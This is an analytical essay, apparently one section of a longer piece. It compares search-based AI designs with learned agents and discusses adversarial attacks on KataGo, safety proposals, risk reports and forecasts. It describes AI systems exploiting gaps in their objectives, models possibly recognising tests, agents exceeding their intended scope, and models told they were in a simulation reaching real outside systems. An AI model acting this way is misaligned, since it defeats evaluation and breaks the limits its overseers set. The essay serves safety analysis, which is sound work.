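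In slides from a 2024 talk, LeCun (2024) described the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers use to make language models behave well. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun drew this contrast explicitly. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the remaining risk to that of airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. He still held this general view in April 2026, when Brown University (2026) reported his case for planning with world models.

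*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a difficult problem in the hand-written part of the cost module. Engineers can write a cost for a low battery or for too much force on a robot's arm because sensors measure both, but no sensor measures whether a robot has deceived its owner. The designers could train a network to estimate deception, but then the part of the objective that people most wanted to read would be learned instead of written.

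*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, asks for a numerical guarantee. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows how far the system satisfies the specification according to the model. For the warehouse robot, the specification might be that the chance of hitting a person is below one in a million per shift. The paper would require the world model to cover how people walk, but not effects that are irrelevant to the specification. Where possible, the model should also err on the side of caution, for example by assuming that anyone nearby might step in any direction at any moment.

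Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Engineers can measure the limits of people's walking speeds, but nobody has a comparable model of how a million readers will react to an AI system's advice. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model from experience and build a simpler symbolic version that a program can verify, while measuring the error between the two. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because an error in one part can lead to a dangerous decision. A planner makes this problem worse because it looks for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates, even if the model is right about almost everything else.

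*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) goes further and proposes a Scientist AI that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue plans of its own. To keep it that way, the paper suggests a training objective that does not depend on what happens when the system interacts with the world. A system trained on the effects of its answers could learn to give answers that change people's behaviour, but a system trained only to explain fixed data would gain nothing by doing so. People could use the Scientist AI for research, including research on building more capable AI safely, or as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

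Of these three proposals, only LeCun's depends directly on the claim that a programmed search is safer than a network acting alone. In his design, explicit search chooses the actions. Guaranteed Safe AI can work with any kind of agent because its assurance comes from the verifier. In Bengio and colleagues' proposal, safety depends on the system having no goal.

### What a written objective leaves out

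A written objective can omit something that matters, and a stronger search is more likely to find a plan that exploits the omission. Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans for the warehouse saves time by leaving crates across a fire exit. The formula has no term for fire exits, so such a plan beats every acceptable one. A search that examines 100 random plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding one, and a search that examines 100,000 is almost certain to. Engineers who tested the robot with the smaller search would probably conclude that the formula was safe. Gaps of this kind allowed AlphaEvolve to exploit numerical integration and the AI CUDA Engineer to produce false speed-ups.

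The log is also harder to read than the small example suggests. Reading a tree of 10 million positions at one per second would take a person nearly four months without sleep. A program can print just the most-visited line, but that line shows the replies the search predicts, not why it rejected the others. The reasons lie in the network's values, each of which is a single number. A person can't read the positions in MuZero's tree at all.

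Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a further objection in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A trained network might itself learn to search, and it might judge plans by a different standard from the one its developers trained it on. If every maze in training had a green exit, a network that looks for exits and one that looks for green things would get the same scores. Developers would notice the difference only when a maze had a grey exit and a green chair. If the network that looks for green things supplied the values for a programmed search, the search would head for the chair even though the goal written in the code was the exit.

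The experiments on Leela's policy network found look-ahead, which is one ingredient of such an internal search, but did not test whether the network had a separate goal. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a possible benefit in programmed search, because the more searching a program does outside the network, the less the network gains by learning to search internally.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

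KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns from self-play and chooses moves with MCTS, much as AlphaGo Zero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own side of the games. In its search tree, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers therefore learned to exploit KataGo's particular mistakes, whereas a program in ordinary self-play models its opponent as a copy of itself.

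The first attacker was trained with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo treated those stones as lost and passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules the stray stones stopped KataGo from scoring the area. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, but it won 1.2 percent of those games.

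When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, roughly equal to eight of AlphaGo Zero's simulations, this attacker's success rate fell to 15 percent. At 32 visits, the attacker could no longer exploit KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early, and the first attacker lost every game. They trained a second attacker against this version, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

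The second attacker also beat KataGo without the extra rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker won 41 games at 1 million visits and 36 at 10 million. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3 percent is too large for that.

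The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

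### Why more search helped only partly

A tree search can correct a bad estimate if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. For example, if a program passes too early in Go, the opponent can end the game by passing too, and the simulator then counts the score. The loss comes so soon that even a small search can find it.

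The ring takes longer to capture. Wang and colleagues found that the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake in games where KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after it in games where KataGo used 10 million. The attacker in the 10-million-visit games had trained against much larger searches and had apparently learned to set deeper traps. If each position has five plausible moves, two more moves multiply the number of lines to examine by 25.

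MCTS also spends few visits on a danger that the network doesn't detect. If the network rates every move as winning for KataGo, the one move that saves the ring looks no better than the rest. Even when a simulation finds the capture, the move's value changes little at first, because the search averages its results. If a move has averaged 0.98 over 1,000 visits and the next simulation ends in a certain loss, worth −1, the average falls only to 0.978. Many more simulations have to follow the losing line before the move starts to look bad.

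Wang and colleagues checked that KataGo judged positions better with more search, because their attacker modeled an opponent that does not search, and a searching KataGo could have won more often just by being harder to predict. They took ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, it had chosen a wrong move every time. With 5,000 it found a winning move in two positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

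They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Defences and new attackers

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness itself. The first was already in use by KataGo's developer, who started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings in them. The second was more intensive, with nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against what the attacker found. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case filters that each cover a small area of the board had trouble with large rings.

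Both kinds of training worked well against the attackers that KataGo had trained against. Newly trained attackers won again:

| Defended version of KataGo | Attacker's training, as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |

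The May network had more practice with rings than the December one, but it faced a different attacker, so its worse result doesn't mean the practice harmed it. The transformer lost 78 percent of its games at 65,536 visits, so convolution was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself rarely sees positions that neither side would create.

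They also proposed a measure of how well search makes up for such weaknesses. It compares how quickly more search improves a program's results against an attacker with how quickly it improves them against a copy of the program with a fixed search budget. Suppose ten times more search lets a program beat its ordinary self in 90 percent of games, but raises its wins against an attacker only from 10 to 20 percent. The extra search then improves its normal play but does little to fix the weakness. None of the defended programs did well on this measure against the strongest attackers.

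Search was a much better defense against other attackers. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the program from the nine-round experiment when that program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Another led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, blocked the capture. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits and did much worse as KataGo searched more.

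In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explained why the gift is easier to fix than the ring. The gift is a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The superko rule almost never matters, so changing it hardly affects the network's predictions in these positions. But the simulator always applies the rule, so a search that looks a few moves ahead finds the problem. Ring fights have an enormous number of variations, and self-play produces too few of them for the network to learn the general pattern.

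*ResTNet* (2024), a later and more successful design, mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It substantially reduced the existing ring attacker's average success rate from 70 percent. But Tseng and colleagues' defended programs had also done well against existing attackers, so a fair test would train a new attacker against ResTNet.

These experiments test resistance to a deliberate attack, not whether a system has the wrong goal. KataGo's objective was correct and its simulator was exact. Its errors came from its learned judgement, and search reduced them but required a lot of computation. The warehouse robot's judgement is fine, but its formula ignores fire exits, so more search would make matters worse. An operator who doesn't know where the error lies therefore can't tell whether more search would make a system safer.

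### The evidence on learned agents

The evidence that learned agents are safe also has gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether its Claude models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases its argument partly on experience with earlier models and tests of current ones. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

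The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concluded that the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models themselves, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

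*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a wider problem, which is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and can't easily tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment tests. KataGo's weakness also went unnoticed for years, even though many professionals used the program. But the researchers who found it could measure failure by counting the games KataGo lost, and nobody has an equally clear measure for bad goals.

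### Comparing the two kinds of system

| | Search toward a written objective | End-to-end learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | People can read and edit it, but it may omit something important | People state the task in a prompt, and training determines how the agent treats it |
| Inspectable plan | The program can log candidates and scores, but the reasons for the scores stay inside a network | The agent can write out its reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choice |
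| Bounded actions | The list of moves and any verifier set the limits | Permissions and any verifier set the limits |
| New situations | More search can correct some errors, if the simulator is still accurate | Behaviour depends on what carried over from training, unless someone adds a separate check |

The clearest safety advantage of explicit search is that people can read the system's goal, at least when the goal is easy to define. The rules of Go fully define winning, and no one has to infer from KataGo's behaviour that it is trying to win. The advantage shrinks for a goal like "help this customer", because the designers would have to train a network to score helpfulness, and they couldn't read from the network what earns a high score.

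Search logs and a language model's written reasoning are more evenly matched as records of a system's plans. A search log records which candidates the program scored, whereas written reasoning is another output of the network and may not reflect how the model chose. But written reasoning is in ordinary language and may include why a plan seemed good, which visit counts don't show. Neither record would have warned a person about the ring attack in time. KataGo's log would have shown a winning position until it was nearly too late.

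The actions a system can take depend mostly on what people connect it to. KataGo can place a stone or pass, and its network has the same choices when it plays without search. People usually give learned agents much wider permissions because they want the agents to do more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with internet access in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. A tree search with the same access, scored on solving the task, would also have needed limits.

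Both kinds of system can fail badly in situations that their training did not cover. The ring attack is an example from a system that uses search. For learned agents, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which models that had been told they were in a simulation got into real outside systems. With explicit search, operators can also let the program search longer, but this helps only while the simulator matches the new situation, so a warehouse robot with no model of ice won't learn about ice by examining more plans.

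AlphaProof does well on all four points, partly because it can do so little. Its goal is a formal statement, its finished plan is a proof that anyone can check, and its only actions are proof tactics. On an unfamiliar problem, the worst it can do is waste computation or prove a theorem that was mistranslated from the original problem.

Most useful work needs a longer list of actions. Suppose AlphaProof could prove that a payment program never sends the same payment twice, and then install the program on a bank's computers. The proof would be just as reliable, but it would not rule out payments to the wrong account unless someone had included that condition in the theorem.

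## What forecasters inferred about general agents, and what followed

People drew conclusions about AI in general from AlphaGo even before it played Lee Sedol. In January 2016, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and programmed search. The expert saw great potential in such combinations and thought superhuman Go was probably within reach. AlphaGo beat Lee in Seoul two months later. Forecasts about general agents are harder to score, because few forecasters gave both a date and a probability.

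### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long argued about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts built by many companies mattered more than a program's basic design. If he was right, no single laboratory should pull far ahead.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's position. One laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the program, and produced a stronger player after three days of self-play. Go programs had advanced from never beating a professional to playing far beyond human strength in about two years. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against such speed. He wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI",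 but thought it could still show how quickly abilities can grow.

Hanson replied that software had always included simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real work needs complicated combinations of tools, so he did not expect discovering another one to give its owner a lead across the whole economy. *How Different AGI Software*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias from an earlier exchange about Go, made the related point that big jumps in innovation are rare and most gains come from many small improvements.

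The speed of AlphaGo's rise is harder to measure than Yudkowsky's account suggests. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, to May 2017. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they have few reliable ratings to compare with AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Fan also ran on 176 graphics processors, so some of its lead over earlier programs came from using more chips. AlphaGo Zero, which played on only four of Google's chips, is better evidence of improved design.

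Even the three days are calendar time, not total computing time. At 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds of search per move, 4.9 million games would take more than 12 years if played one after another. To finish them in three days, DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once.

Later results favour Yudkowsky on simplicity, because a single language model can now write essays, software and proofs without a separate component for each subject. They favour Hanson on accumulated knowledge, because these models learned from a vast amount of human writing. The evidence is mixed on whether one laboratory can pull ahead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 69.9 percent for its model on a software engineering test, compared with 65.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini leads on business workflows, with 53.9 percent to Fable's 51.4. But Fable scores almost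 twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on a test of freelance work.

### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave 8 percent and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, as recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under contest conditions.

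General models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had asked that the AI exist before the contest, not just by the end of the year. According to a comment on his original post, the market resolved yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

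Yudkowsky had given the event twice Christiano's probability, so if the forecasts fairly represent their views, the result should double the odds an observer gives to Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano's view by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Both forecasts were still poor. Their Brier scores, which square the gap between the probability and the outcome, were 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

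Christiano's forecast was more accurate on the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that in 2025 both laboratories solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, which was much harder than anything AI had solved. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 in 2024, but it took days. Christiano's rules also replaced Problem 6 with Problem 3 when Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, as in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3 that year.

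Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He planned to change them less if the winner could not solve the hardest problems, and it could not. Epoch AI thought even the gold medal was weak evidence of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

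How the models won is more informative than the medal. One commenter on the bet, who had served on an Olympiad-style jury, described how a set of specialized solvers for geometry and equations might score enough points. Christiano thought a win would show that engineering effort mattered more than smoothly scaling general models. But in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's result came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Christiano had named the right event to watch, but Wei's account weakens his reason for expecting a faster takeoff.

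### Marcus's two predictions

On 28 July 2024, Marcus predicted that the generative AI bubble would begin to burst within 12 months. His reasons were that progress had reached a plateau, there was no killer app, hallucinations and foolish errors remained, no company had a lasting advantage, and people were starting to notice. He compared language models to a multiplication table, which is useful for the entries it contains and little help beyond them. He thought better techniques might bring a renaissance after the collapse and a quiet period, and he favoured neurosymbolic techniques.

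The first prediction failed, because both Olympiad results came about a week before his deadline and showed that progress had not plateaued. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. A financial crash is still possible, since a company with large sales can be worth less than investors paid, but it would come after the forecast's 12-month limit.

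Some of his six reasons were accurate. For example, AlphaProof Nexus's failed drafts in 2026 still cited results that did not exist. But he wrongly assumed that such errors would stop people from using the models, when many users can run a test or check an answer.

The second prediction is harder to score because Marcus set no threshold for the rise of hybrids. He wrote that people would have to abandon language models or use them as components of larger systems that reason and plan better. The AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus projects used them as components. Yet general models overtook the specialised hybrids on Olympiad problems and formal conjectures, and the collapse that was supposed to clear the way for hybrids did not come first.

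### Forecasts since 2024

Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with results. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
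| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
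| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

The researchers' estimate of 2054 came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people and was about 28 years too late. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

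Todd gives two other reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal amounts. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, and the next doubling is to 8 percent, not 6.

The largest errors in the table are on tasks where a program or a proof can check the answer. Forecasts that the wider economy would not yet change much were correct. This fits the view that performance improves first on checkable tasks, but the economy would respond slowly even to a very capable agent, because companies take time to reorganise.

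### "Real life has no simulator"

Sceptics inferred from AlphaGo that narrow successes with search say nothing about general agents. Their argument needs three premises:

- Systems like AlphaGo need an exact simulator or an exact way to score results.
- Most useful work offers neither.
- Skills learned with exact feedback do not carry over to work without it.

MuZero weakened the first premise by learning the simulator that its search uses, though it still needed an exact score. The second premise has held up well. The third now matters most, and the Remote Labor Index is the best available test of it. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a human professional's, without a formal rule for success.

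When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. In Todd's terms, going from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is about four doublings in 13 months. That pace must slow soon because two more doublings would pass 100 percent.

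Improvement on office work was less even on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1 percent against a written marking guide, up only slightly from 61.5, and its Elo rating was 15 points below that of Anthropic's own Opus 5.5.

These results refute the view that agents could not do much work without an exact checker, but they do not show that AlphaGo was good evidence about such agents. If Fable learned its freelance skills mainly from human writing, the sceptics could have been right that Go revealed little about general agents but wrong about how soon such agents would arrive. If training with verifiers produced much of the gain, as it did for DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics and programming, then the third premise is false and AlphaGo was more relevant than they thought. Fable's product page does not include the training details needed to decide between these explanations.

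OpenAI's Olympiad model raises the same question. The announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* stresses that the model's answers were proofs several pages long and hard to verify. A model that writes good proofs in English can do more than solve problems where a program can check the final number, but OpenAI has not said how it rewarded the model in training.

### Search added to a broad model

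A more hopeful inference from AlphaGo was that combining a broad model with search would produce a general agent. Hassabis still holds a version of this view. The argument depends on three assumptions: that the model has learned enough about the world to generate sensible plans, that search finds better plans than the model's first attempt, and that something can rank the plans reliably.

Language models have largely supplied the first. The second is true in many experiments, but the gain from elaborate search shrank as models improved, and a plain loop solved the same nine Erdős problems as AlphaProof Nexus's most complex agent. The third remains the weakest. Hassabis cites an "AI co-scientist", in which several agents debate hypotheses using principles from AlphaGo. It independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent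 years developing and testing. The debate could just as easily have selected a plausible error, and it was the researchers' experiments that had shown the hypothesis was right.

It is unclear how much explicit search today's strongest agents use. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can work for days, verify its own results, and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Whether this counts as explicit search depends on whether a fixed program or the model controls the process. A fixed program that runs 20 agents on the same project and keeps the best result is doing explicit search. If the model sets the number of subagents and their tasks, it learned that procedure in training, and the system is closer to an end-to-end learned agent.

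On its page, Anthropic lists the Remote Labor Index result at "high effort" but does not say whether the agent used subagents on these projects or chose among several finished attempts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have been no more specific about Gemini and the October proofs, so outsiders can tell that extra computation helps but not whether a separate program directs it.

Developers could easily test how much explicit search contributes by running the same model on the same freelance projects once with a single attempt and no subagents, once with subagents that the model directs, and once with a program that picks the best of several attempts. If the score fell only from 41 to 38 percent without subagents or multiple attempts, explicit search would explain little of the recent progress. A fall to 15 percent would support Hassabis's view that search is critical.

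### Systems that make their own training data

The third inference came from AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. If a system can produce its own training data, it can improve without waiting for people, so progress toward a general agent could be sudden. The argument holds only if the system can produce data quickly and tell good data from bad, and if each improvement helps it make the next one.

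Self-play met all three conditions in Go. DeepMind could use the rules to label every game, and it could copy the board 1,500 times. But AlphaGo Zero improved only at playing Go, and its practice didn't change its learning algorithm, which people had written. In a stronger form of self-improvement, AI would improve the methods of AI research. Yudkowsky's original argument for foom relied mainly on this stronger form, and he treated AlphaGo Zero as a sign that rapid gains could happen even without it.

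Anthropic is now the best-documented case of AI helping to build AI. METR spent 11 weeks there, examined data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other laboratories' models.

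A doubling in overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' effective labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Suppose compute used to contribute 40 percent of the growth and algorithms 60 percent. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total growth requires algorithms to contribute 160 instead of 60, or about 2.7 times as much. Cotra assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Without extra compute, effective labour has to rise by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about 7. She estimates a factor of about 10 once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

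This supports the premise that AI can contribute to its own improvement. It also surprised specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

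The evidence for suddenness is weaker. Doubling the rate of progress over a year is fast, but far slower than going from random moves to superhuman play in three days. AI research also lacks some of Go's advantages. Testing a new training method can take a lot of compute, and a laboratory cannot run 1,500 copies of its largest experiment. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

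Redactions also prevent outsiders from telling how much of the gain came from models producing training data, how much from models writing code, and how much from programs that search over experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. According to Cotra, the removed material includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

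Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, by November 2027. If progress is still only about twice the old rate by then, one of the later steps in the argument will have failed, even though AI does help with its own development.

### How to count these systems in a forecast

For each success, a forecaster should record who or what checked the result, what resources each attempt used, and what people contributed. The Olympiad bet was useful because it specified much of the first two through official problems, medal thresholds and a time limit. Marcus's forecast about hybrids had no comparable test.

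A higher success rate can make an agent more useful even if the checker stays the same, because fewer of the accepted results are bad. Suppose a client recognises all good freelance work but also accepts one in five of the bad projects. With the 2.5 percent success rate of October 2025, about 89 percent of accepted projects would be bad. With a success rate of 41.3 percent, 22 percent would be. The second agent could be worth hiring to design a company logo, but not a bridge, because a bad bridge design could do far more harm.

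The cost per success has to include failed attempts. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million tokens read from a cache, and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose each attempt at a project uses 1 million new input tokens, 20 million cached tokens and 1 million output tokens. An attempt then costs $8 + $4 + $40 = $52, and at a success rate of 41.3%, each success costs $52 / 0.413, or about $126. If a person paid $60 an hour also spends an hour checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to about $271, more than half of which pays for the person's time.

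Results credited to AI can also require very different amounts of human work. For most of OpenAI's October proofs, a person wrote one prompt, whereas an AlphaEvolve user has to write an evaluator first. Describing both as things "AI did" hides how much of the job an agent could do without help.

"AI will do most freelance work by 2028" is therefore a poor forecast. A better one would be that by the end of 2028 an agent will match professionals on 80 percent of Remote Labor Index projects, given only the client's brief, one attempt and $100 of computation. A developer who ran 20 attempts and had an engineer pick the best would not meet those terms, regardless of the score.
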